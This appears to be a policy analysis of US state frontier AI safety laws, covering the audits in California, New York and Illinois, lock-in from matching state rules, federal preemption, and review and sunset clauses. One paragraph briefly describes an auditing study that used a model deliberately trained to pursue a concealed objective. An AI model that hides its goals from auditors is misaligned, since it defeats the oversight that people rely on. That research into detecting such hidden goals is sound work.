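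Or they may have wanted an advantage over rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the stricter rules OpenAI later requested in SB 53 could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he thought they might also be necessary. He was not discussing the Illinois bill. OpenAI had told Governor Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. But SB 315's audit doesn't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so any advantage would mainly be over start-ups that later grow past that threshold.

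OpenAI's statements suggest another motive, to have the same modest rule everywhere. In April, it supported a different Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm, while warning against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, later called the blanket support an oversight and said the company had never backed the liability shield. In July, Lehane praised the Illinois audits but warned states against "mission creep", including "highly technical reviews" that he thought federal experts should conduct (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). An audit that checks compliance without judging the safeguards fits that position.

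By September OpenAI had changed its position. Lehane (2026) announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that the company had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities, and that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". Low cost and a wish for uniform rules probably explain OpenAI's support for SB 315 better than a wish to keep out competitors does. Real concern, or a wish to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, better explains the later change. A better test of both companies will come when a legislature is close to giving an outsider the power to reject their safeguards. AB 1, which would have the state assign evaluators, may provide that test.

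### What American accountants did with their mandate

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a test of whether an audit profession protects a rule that creates its work. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess the internal controls behind its financial reports, and requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. In the Illinois audit, the auditor also examines a company's procedures and the company pays.

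The work was lucrative. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenues of about $5 billion and found that complying with section 404 cost them an average of $4.36 million in the first year. If the income a rule generates were enough to protect it, section 404 should have been very hard to weaken.

Yet Congress and the regulators repeatedly weakened the audit requirement. In 2007 the board that oversees auditors replaced its original, expensive standard for these audits with a simpler one after only three years. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the outside audit, over the objections of the accounting firms' association and several investor groups. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted more small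 companies. Each time, the companies that paid for the audits wanted relief, and the auditors couldn't stop them from getting it.

The accountants had more success opposing change when their clients agreed with them. In 2011 the same oversight board asked whether companies should have to change audit firms every few years, so that auditors would be less anxious to please a long-standing client. Accounting firms and the companies they audited both opposed the idea. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea soon afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether rotation improves audits, so the rule may not have been an improvement. The EU adopted a form of rotation in 2014.

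For AI, this history suggests that auditors alone won't keep an outdated rule in force. The greater risk is a rule that suits both auditors and developers. A compliance audit requirement could become one, since it gives auditors steady work and gives developers a favourable signed report without anyone questioning their safeguards. If a legislature then proposed to replace that audit with an assessment of whether the safeguards work, auditors might lack the skills to do it and developers might prefer to avoid it. No such alliance exists so far. The largest trade associations still oppose compulsory audits, while Anthropic has asked for tougher ones.

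### Can auditors also make the rules stricter?

People who earn their living from a rule may want more rules like it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", because California's two laws prepare the ground for further requirements. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after the auditor bills, already requires companies that offer companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Audit firms that also do child-safety audits will depend less on any one frontier safety law.

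Legislators may also learn from audits what a stricter law should contain. After a few years of Illinois reports, officials could see which promises developers break and which are too vague to check. Trade associations have argued against requiring audits because there are too few qualified auditors, and that argument would weaken. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, already goes beyond Illinois. It would require licensed private organisations to check large developers' compliance twice a year and assess whether their frameworks are adequate.

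Some of these workers depend on the existing rules more than others. An evaluator who can find dangerous capabilities in a model will be useful under almost any safety law, but someone who mainly checks a company's records against the required contents of a framework has much more to lose if the rules change. Illinois asks for technical expertise, which helps, but most of the report it requires is this kind of record-checking.

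A more ambitious answer to lock-in is to let methods of oversight compete. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which. A regulator with a better method could then win a licence and take customers from the others without waiting for the legislature to amend a statute. SB 813 borrows the idea of letting applicants propose their own methods, but it sets no outcome and does not require developers to hire anyone.

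Credit rating agencies show how this could go wrong. From 1975 the SEC used ratings from agencies it recognised in its financial rules, and the companies that issued bonds paid for those ratings. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that when a third large agency, Fitch, gained ground on the two leaders, the leaders' ratings rose and predicted default less accurately. Competition had rewarded agencies for pleasing the companies that paid them. Congress ordered regulators to remove the references to ratings from their rules in 2010, but the SEC was still doing so in 2023.

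Rating agencies face a regular test because some bonds default every year. A private AI regulator whose methods had stopped working might look as good as any other until a catastrophe happened. The government would need another way to compare regulators, and could give each one a model with a deliberately hidden flaw. Anthropic researchers tried this with four teams in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue a concealed objective. Three teams found the objective, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data. State officials have yet to write the criteria for designation under SB 813, and could include a similar test.

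## Does agreement between jurisdictions make the design harder to leave?

When states have similar AI safety laws, a developer can satisfy them all with one set of documents. If one state replaces its law alone, that set will no longer satisfy every state, and developers will complain to the legislature that made the change.

### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals. Six come from American states: California's vetoed SB 1047 and its successor SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments, and a model framework that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS chose Anthropic's text over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic had published it during the main state debates to inform them.

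All nine expect a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models' risks, and take measures to reduce them. Their scope differs in four ways.

| Respect | How the rules differ |
|---|---|
| Who has duties | California's SB 53 and New York's law cover only developers. Illinois and Michigan add auditors, and SB 1047 would have added operators of computing clusters |
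| Which models count | Most of the state bills start at 10^26 operations. Michigan's counts spending on computing power instead. The EU starts at 10^25 and can designate smaller models |
| Which risks count | All the state bills cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, and most add loss of control. The EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation |
| How severe the harm must be | Current state bills require more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm |

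This agreement is weaker evidence for the design than it looks. Companies negotiated the Seoul commitments and wrote one of the other texts, and New York and Illinois borrowed from California. The sample also leaves out different kinds of rules, such as China's requirement that providers of some AI services register their models and pass a security assessment. CSIS itself describes the shared measures as the minimum everyone involved could accept.

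### How New York came to match California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

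Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. By the time she negotiated with legislators in December, California had passed SB 53, which she could offer as a substitute. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. At first she treated it as her best offer.

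The legislators won back some of their bill. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. But they lost the ban on unsafe deployment and a coverage test based on computing costs, which would have applied to well-funded developers with little revenue. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists a mandatory audit and whistleblower protections among the losses, but the text that passed in June 2025 contains neither, and CSIS traces both to an earlier version.

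Even the preamble of New York's amended law shows its Californian origin. California's legislature had found that California was "leading the world" in AI innovation, thanks partly to "the state's remarkable public and private universities". The amendments, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeat this finding word for word but apply it to New York.

The rules on what a developer's safety document must contain changed in substance from one law to the next. The Illinois wording below comes from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as printed before final passage.

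| Law | What the developer's document must describe |
|---|---|
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | "reasonable protections and procedures that, if successfully implemented would appropriately reduce the risk" of critical harm |
| California, September 2025 | "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects |
| New York, as amended in March 2026 | "in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten subjects |
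| Illinois, 2026 | "how the large frontier developer approaches" the same ten subjects |

Under New York's first wording, the attorney general could have argued in court that a company's protections were unreasonable or wouldn't reduce the risk. California's wording rules out that argument because it only requires companies to describe their protections. New York's amended version requires more detail but still sets no standard for the protections themselves. Illinois legislators could choose between the two enacted versions, and they adopted California's weaker wording but New York's 72-hour deadline.

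CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have created a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it once it became law. The New York negotiations partly support this, since the governor wanted a milder law and SB 53 was a complete text that another large state had already accepted. But New York could have kept its ban on unsafe deployment without conflicting with California's law, so a wish for matching rules can't fully explain the ban's removal. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped such bans because of industry opposition and concern about the burden, both of which predate SB 53.

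### Why law firms call it a national standard

Davis Wright Tremaine writes that California, New York and Illinois have created "a de facto national compliance standard". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and explains that each state's law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users there. In practice, the laws cover every major developer in the world, because none is likely to give up customers in those states. No federal law sets a different rule, and the three states share their main definitions, so a developer has little reason to treat users in other states differently.

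Laws that match also save companies money. Crowell & Moring advises companies to build a single programme for all three states around the strictest reporting deadline. Latham & Watkins expects existing programmes to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Law firms earn fees from this work, but the largest developers seem to agree with them. OpenAI described the three laws as the beginnings of a national framework. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, the company published its own governance framework, designed to align with the three laws.

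No single body enforces the standard. Each state can sue under its own law, and two attorneys general could disagree about whether the same framework is adequate. New York's new office can also write further rules, which California's law doesn't provide for. The three laws may therefore come to require different things, even if no legislature amends them.

### Copying, shared advisers and independent agreement

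If several governments had independently arrived at the same design, that would be evidence that the design is good. It would also make lock-in less likely, since lock-in requires a better alternative. Copying is much weaker evidence, because it may show only that the first text was convenient. The wording in New York and Illinois leaves no doubt that legislators copied.

The EU's Code appeared in July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law, so Europe did not copy California. CSIS also doubts that California copied Europe, and argues that the two texts developed together between 2023 and 2025 with help from many of the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after its veto, became chair of the group that worked on technical risk mitigation for the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote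 the report that Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53. The same few companies lobbied in both places, and some of the same civil society groups took part, in some cases with money from the same philanthropic funders.

South Korea's AI Basic Act can't be a copy of SB 53 either, since the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, before SB 53 became law. The act took effect in January 2026 and requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government sets the threshold by decree. But South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit seven months before the vote, so its legislators were not working in complete isolation.

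China is the best candidate for independent agreement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidance from 2024 and 2025 that lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to assess their models before making them public. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

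Zhang and colleagues' own evidence gives mixed support to their claim that this is part of a trend in which jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions". The Shanghai framework recommends Western tests of biological knowledge, and three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments. But China's binding rules mostly concern content, discrimination and similar harms, and they require an official review before release, which no American state does. Chinese practice also lags behind the documents. None of the three Seoul signatories has published the framework it promised, and in a survey by Concordia AI only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

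The governments mostly agree because they copied one another or listened to the same advisers. Few people understood frontier models in 2023, so governments had good reason to consult those advisers, who may well have been right. But if the advisers all missed something, the laws probably omit it too.

### Adding a rule is easier than replacing one

Suppose a developer spends $1 million a year on release reports that satisfy three states. A better law would replace them with quarterly reports on the whole company, which would also cost $1 million a year. When the first state switches, the developer's bill rises to $2 million, because the other two states still require the old reports. The bill doesn't fall back to $1 million until all three have switched, so the first state seems to be doubling the burden. Farrell and Saloner found this "excess inertia" among firms, and here it affects legislatures.

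If California made developers handle their models more safely, people everywhere would be better protected, but only about one American in nine lives there. California's legislators would hear most of the objections, while many of the people who benefited couldn't vote for them.

A rule that a state adds on top of the shared ones is much easier to defend. A developer can meet both a 15-day deadline and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, and hiring an auditor for Illinois doesn't break any California law. The added rule may be expensive, but the developer doesn't have to run two incompatible systems. Agreement between states should therefore favour layering over replacement. Consistent with this, New York and Illinois added shorter deadlines, registration and audits to California's template, and neither replaced the company-written framework or the report at release. But the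 first and third of these laws came less than a year apart, so there has been little time to attempt a replacement.

SB 53 also gives agreement some legal weight. When a state department recommends its annual changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must consider whether the definition reflects "widely accepted national and international standards", according to the text on ETO AGORA. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. Each state that copies California's figure of 10^26 operations therefore makes that figure look more widely accepted, even though copying adds no evidence about which models are dangerous.

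If governments accepted each other's paperwork, it would be easier for one of them to change its requirements first. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as meeting some of the bill's requirements if the developer agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements. If California and New York had a similar clause, a state could replace its release reports without making developers produce both the old kind and the new. Each state would still have to decide whether another government's rules were good enough.

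### Can one strict state pull the others along?

Matching laws can also help a stricter rule spread. A company that uses one framework nationwide will have that framework audited to comply with Illinois law and must publish a summary that anyone can read, so people in other states, such as Texas, benefit without a law of their own.

The idea of requiring audits by law has also spread. Illinois passed an audit requirement after California had dropped one, and in June OpenAI proposed annual audits in its blueprint for a federal law. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of the independent verification model used in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill, said after the negotiations that his state had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Illinois's law supports that claim better than New York's, which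 ended up close to California's SB 53.

This is evidence against the idea that agreement freezes the rules. But a stricter state can pull the others only towards rules it has enacted. New York's ban on unsafe deployment never took effect, so no company reorganised its work around it and no other state could point to a year of experience with it. Illinois's audit checks compliance with the existing kind of framework. A state leading others to a different design would be much stronger evidence, but none has done so yet.

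### Preemption

A state that departs from the shared template risks complaints and higher costs. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would be the strongest form of lock-in because a state couldn't depart at all.

The Trump administration has pursued federal preemption of state AI laws since a proposed ten-year ban on such laws failed in Congress in 2025. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court, outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override them. Governor Hochul signed New York's act a week later and praised it as a "unified benchmark" with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment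 because it reduced "patchwork policy". The administration also objected to a patchwork of state laws when arguing for preemption, so the threat of preemption may have encouraged states to align their laws.

An executive order alone probably can't override these state laws. Zhang and colleagues write that doing so generally requires an act of Congress, and Crowell & Moring doubts that a standard from the commission would survive a legal challenge without clear authority from Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. The draft Great American AI Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, followed on 4 June and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Democrats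 rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The effect on lock-in depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum standard. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If that were a minimum standard, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines, and a state could still try a different design. If it were a maximum, both deadlines would become unenforceable and no state could test anything stricter. Congress would then have to find the rule's faults without seeing how an alternative worked in practice.

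ARI warns that Congress "could lock in a standard that cannot keep up with an evolving technology". California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so it can probably correct SB 53 when it needs to, whereas a federal law can take years to change even when most people agree on the change. ARI would therefore accept a federal law only if an agency could adjust which models and developers the law covers, what frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report. ARI wants stricter regulation, but its point about speed doesn't depend on that. Even three years would be a long time to keep a compute threshold fixed, because training is quickly becoming more efficient.

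Preemption could also free the states from an outdated design. A federal law would change the rules in every state on the same day, so no state would have to go first. If Congress adopted a much better design as a national maximum, developers could drop the old one sooner than if fifty legislatures had to act separately. The same problem would return when the new design became outdated. Whether a maximum helps therefore depends on how good the first version is and whether someone has the power to revise it.

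Agreement among the states makes it easier for Congress to replace their laws with a federal version, at the risk of losing the design they already have. Under the "reverse federalism" plan in OpenAI's June blueprint, Congress would write into federal law what California, New York and Illinois have in common, add evaluations by a federal testing body, and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress could override the state laws at once, while the tests and qualified assessors that the federal system needs might take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could be free of the old rules with no working new ones to follow. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, under which officials had still not settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later. To guard against a weak substitute, Illinois's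 act lets developers follow a federal rule instead only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits, but this clause would give no protection against a federal law that overrode the whole act.

After the Democratic victory in the November 2026 midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive but thinks a federal standard and closer ties with Europe are possible. Even a federal standard that barred states from setting stricter rules would apply only in the United States. Companies selling models in Europe would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements there, so American legislators could at least see how a different set of rules works.

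## Can review dates, expiry dates and updating powers keep the rules open to change?

A standard that several governments share locks them in less if somebody can correct it without replacing it. Legislators have four main ways to allow this, which differ most in what happens when everyone is too busy or too divided to act.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to re-examine the law on a schedule and report on it, but the law stays in force whatever they find, and legislators can ignore the report. Delegated power lets an agency change a specified part of the law, such as a compute threshold, by regulation. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but it might not use the power.

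The remaining option is to write a broad principle and let regulators, courts or standards bodies work out what it requires. New York's legislature did this in 2025 when it barred models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Had that ban survived, a judge in 2030 could have compared a developer's conduct with that of careful developers at the time, without any amendment to the law. But developers find out late what such a law requires. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed rules are worth writing when many people do the same thing often, while a broad standard is better when cases are rare and varied. Few companies train frontier models and each model is different, so a broad principle suits frontier AI better than it suits most subjects.

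### What the AI laws contain

The California and New York laws have no expiry date, and neither do the Illinois provisions on developers. The only part of SB 53 that expires automatically is a consortium planning a public computing cluster, which dissolves when it delivers its report. All three states chose review clauses, as did the EU, which also delegated some power.

| Law | What officials must review | First report | What officials can change themselves |
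|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Three definitions that decide who is covered | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | None of those definitions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Any part of the law | From January 2028, then yearly | Reporting and publication duties, which they can extend |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Any part of the law | By 1 January 2029, then yearly | None of the definitions |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | The lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and the whole act every four years | August 2029 for the whole act | The compute threshold and the criteria for designating models |

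California's Department of Technology may recommend a different kind of definition, but its instructions make another compute threshold the easiest thing to propose. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) directs the department to aim for definitions that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A definition based on dangerous abilities can't be applied before training, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it exists.

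The department's advice also takes time to become law. Suppose the department recommends a new definition on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes it that September. An ordinary California statute would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a new compute threshold could be out of date before it took effect. The legislature can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

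New York's office has more freedom. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets it make rules to implement the law and consider new reporting requirements, for example on what a developer learned after a critical incident. The rulemaking section does not mention the definitions, so presumably only the legislature can change the compute and revenue thresholds. In Illinois, the General Assembly's text requires the emergency management agency to include "recommended updates to this Act, if any" in its yearly report. A separate Illinois bill from February 2026 would have given the job of recommending updates to the state's technology department, as in California (BillTrack50, 2026).

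Europe's arrangement is the strongest of the four on this point. The European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the power then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission therefore needs no vote of approval to change the threshold or keep its power, whereas California's old definition stays in place if no one acts.

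The Code of Practice is even easier to revise, because it isn't legislation. Under the AI Act, the European AI Office must encourage reviews of such codes as appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge, and the Code's drafters envisaged a review at least every two years. On that schedule, the first would come by the summer of 2027. But the Code can only add detail to the AI Act's four broad duties. Attaching those duties to companies instead of models would require amending the act itself.

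### The updating power that California dropped

California came close to giving officials a similar power. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could change by regulation which models the law covered. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was narrower and would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the new definition could use capabilities or money instead of compute. If the attorney general issued no regulation, the old definition would stay in force.

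By the 5 September version of the bill, yearly advice from the Department of Technology had replaced the updating power. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among changes made "to address opposition concerns", alongside the removal of audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and gave no separate reason for it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's analysis also quoted the expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned after his veto, which called for mechanisms "to change the metrics altogether" as well as to update the numbers.

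Losing this power mattered, but the power was limited. The attorney general could not have used it to bring in companies that had few resources or were well behind the frontier. If such a company was dangerous, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal instead. The power also could change only which companies had duties. California could have used it to respond within months to Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the compute threshold, but not to move the safety checks ahead of internal use or let an outsider reject a framework.

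SB 27, one of the bills introduced in December 2026, would delegate far more. According to Mowshowitz, it would let the government decide how the bill's limits on AI research and capability growth change over time. That would keep the limits current, but it would also expose the official who sets them to heavy lobbying.

### What have the reviews produced?

There is almost no record to judge yet, because the first deadline, California's, is 1 January 2027. In the first week of December, before that deadline, the sponsors of AB 1 in the legislature proposed a lower compute threshold and a spending test. Three weeks earlier, the Governor of California had released next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, which go well beyond the three definitions that the department must review. This suggests that incidents and political attention have done more than the review clause to reopen the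 law.

A review may still help by supplying evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. But the reporting rules are so narrow that they may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. A summary with few incidents could mean that little went wrong, or that developers had no duty to report the incidents that occurred.

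### When does an expiry date improve a law?

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 states had one within five years. Several later dropped or suspended the reviews because they took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

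Jacob Gersen's article *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best-known modern case for temporary laws. Its main argument is that a legislature acting soon after discovering a new danger knows less than it will in a few years, and an expiry date forces it to decide again with better evidence. Gersen therefore thought that temporary laws should be the usual response to newly recognised risks. They also shift power from a law's supporters to its opponents, because supporters must assemble a majority to renew the law instead of opponents having to assemble one to repeal it.

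In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguished sunset clauses from experimental laws. Both are temporary, but an experimental law applies to only some people or places, so that officials can compare them with everyone else before deciding whether to extend it. For AI, this might mean requiring half of the covered developers to get outside approval of their safeguards for two years. With perhaps ten developers, the groups would be too small for statistics, but regulators would still learn how long approvals take and what reviewers find. Ranchordás thought both kinds of law could help legislation keep up with innovation, provided that they are seriously evaluated before they expire.

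Critics reply that renewal votes invite lobbying and bargaining. Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax breaks give interest groups a reason to keep lobbying, and legislators a reason to keep those groups anxious about renewal. Politicians can also use a bill that has to pass as leverage for unrelated demands. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor held up a bill that would have extended several state agencies, including the one that licenses doctors. This forced a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use.

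Suppose a law has a 70 percent chance of still being useful when its expiry date arrives. Losing a useful law would do the public 100 points of harm, and keeping a useless one would do 30. Without an expiry date, a useless law survives 80 percent of the time, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.8 × 30, or 7.2 points. An expiry date that halves this survival rate reduces the expected harm to 3.6 points. But if it also gives a useful law a 20 percent chance of lapsing, it adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 100, or 14 points, and the total rises to 17.6. With these numbers, the expiry date reduces expected harm only if a useful law's chance of lapsing is below about 5 percent.

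The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates when an expiry date works well. Useful evidence has to arrive before the date, and the people who vote have to see it. A lapse has to be either unlikely or fairly harmless. It also helps if opponents of the law can't win simply by stalling.

The last two conditions explain why the draft Great American AI Act's three-year limit on suspending state laws was more sensible than it might appear. If Congress had done nothing by the deadline, the states would have regained their powers, so the lapse would not have left the country without rules.

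### The assault weapons ban and the PATRIOT Act

On 13 September 1994, President Clinton signed a ten-year federal ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic weapons, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep and resell weapons and magazines made before the ban. The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department's research institute in 2004. Criminals were using the banned guns less, but so many older magazines remained in circulation that Koper thought it was too early to judge definitively how the ban had affected gun crime. He expected renewing it to have a small effect at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

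In March 2004, the US Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the federal assault weapons ban for another ten years, as part of a bill to protect gun makers from lawsuits. It then rejected the whole bill, 90 to 8. Leaders in the House of Representatives never held a vote on renewal, and the ban ended that September. Because the ban was temporary, its opponents could wait for it to expire, whereas repealing a permanent ban would have required majorities in both chambers and a president willing to sign the repeal.

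Researchers still disagree about whether the ban reduced mass shootings, so it is uncertain how much the country lost when it expired. The case is worrying for AI because ten years was too short to learn whether the ban worked, as its effects depended on old magazines slowly wearing out. It is even harder to learn within a fixed term whether a law prevents rare catastrophes.

The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates failed in a different way. Congress passed the Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, including section 215, which let investigators obtain business records with a secret court order. Congress then extended both once in 2009, once in 2010 and twice in 2011.

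During those years the government was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It did not tell the public that it read the law as allowing this, and many members of Congress did not know when they voted. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013. The federal privacy oversight board then reported that it could not find one threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress had repeatedly renewed the power before it had this finding.

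The expiry date became useful once the facts were public. When section 215 came up for renewal in June 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension, and the temporary powers lapsed. Without the deadlines, Congress might have had no natural occasion to make either decision.

California's legislators could end up as poorly informed as Congress was in 2011. SB 53 lets officials send the legislature reports of critical incidents and complaints from employees, but it doesn't list developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use among the documents they may send. Legislators reviewing the rules on internal use without those summaries would depend largely on what the companies chose to say. New York's law lets its office share such summaries with other government bodies.

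### A worked example for an AI law

If California rewrote the review provisions of SB 53, the basic duties to keep a framework, report incidents and protect employees should have no expiry date, because losing them by accident would do much more harm than keeping them a few years too long. For the parts most likely to go out of date, the law would specify who reviews them, what evidence the reviewer uses and what happens if nobody acts.

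| Part of the law | Who reviews it | Evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models and companies are covered | Department of Technology, every year | Confidential figures on each model's training compute and abilities, and on each company's research spending | The department's new definition takes effect after 90 days |
| Which harms and incidents count | The department and outside experts, every two years | Incident and near-miss reports, including voluntary ones | New items become reportable, but create no other duties |
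| When checks happen, and who judges the safeguards | An independent panel, every three years | Dangers that tests missed, and experience under other governments' rules | Existing duties continue, and developers must also obtain an outside opinion on their frameworks |

If the department found in January 2028 that six of the ten most capable models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it could propose to cover every general-purpose model from any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The new definition would take effect in April unless the legislature passed a bill to stop it. Under SB 53 as it stands, the same change would need a bill and would ordinarily take effect in January 2029 at the earliest.

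Expiry dates would suit any exemptions the department grants, such as those for clearly weaker models. Each exemption could end after two years unless the department renewed it based on fresh evidence. If one lapsed by accident, the company would have some paperwork to do, but the public would not be put in danger.

The last row matters most for lock-in because it covers the features that none of the existing updating powers can change. The panel would have to name the best alternative to the current design, estimate what switching would cost, and publish its answer. A statute can't force a future legislature to vote on that answer, but it can make delay less attractive to developers. Under an ordinary review clause, a developer that likes the existing design benefits from every year the legislature doesn't act. Here, inaction would lead to an outside opinion that the developer might prefer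 to avoid, so it would have a reason to ask for a vote.

That fallback would give supporters of stricter rules a reason to stall instead, and like any other rule, it could outlast its usefulness. It should therefore require only an opinion, not an approval, and last only until the panel's next review. A governor friendly to the industry might also appoint department leaders who would raise the thresholds. Requiring the department to publish its evidence would help, but some of that evidence would have to stay confidential, so a few legislators would need access to the full version.

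None of this works without staff. The NRC had the power to rewrite its reactor rules throughout the decades when they fitted new designs badly, so legal authority alone does not produce a revision. New York makes large developers pay their share of its office's costs, and California could fund the department and the panel the same way. The one change a federal version would need is that stopping a new definition would take an act of Congress, signed by the president or passed over a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber can't cancel an agency's decision by a vote.

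## Have the enacted laws already closed off other designs?

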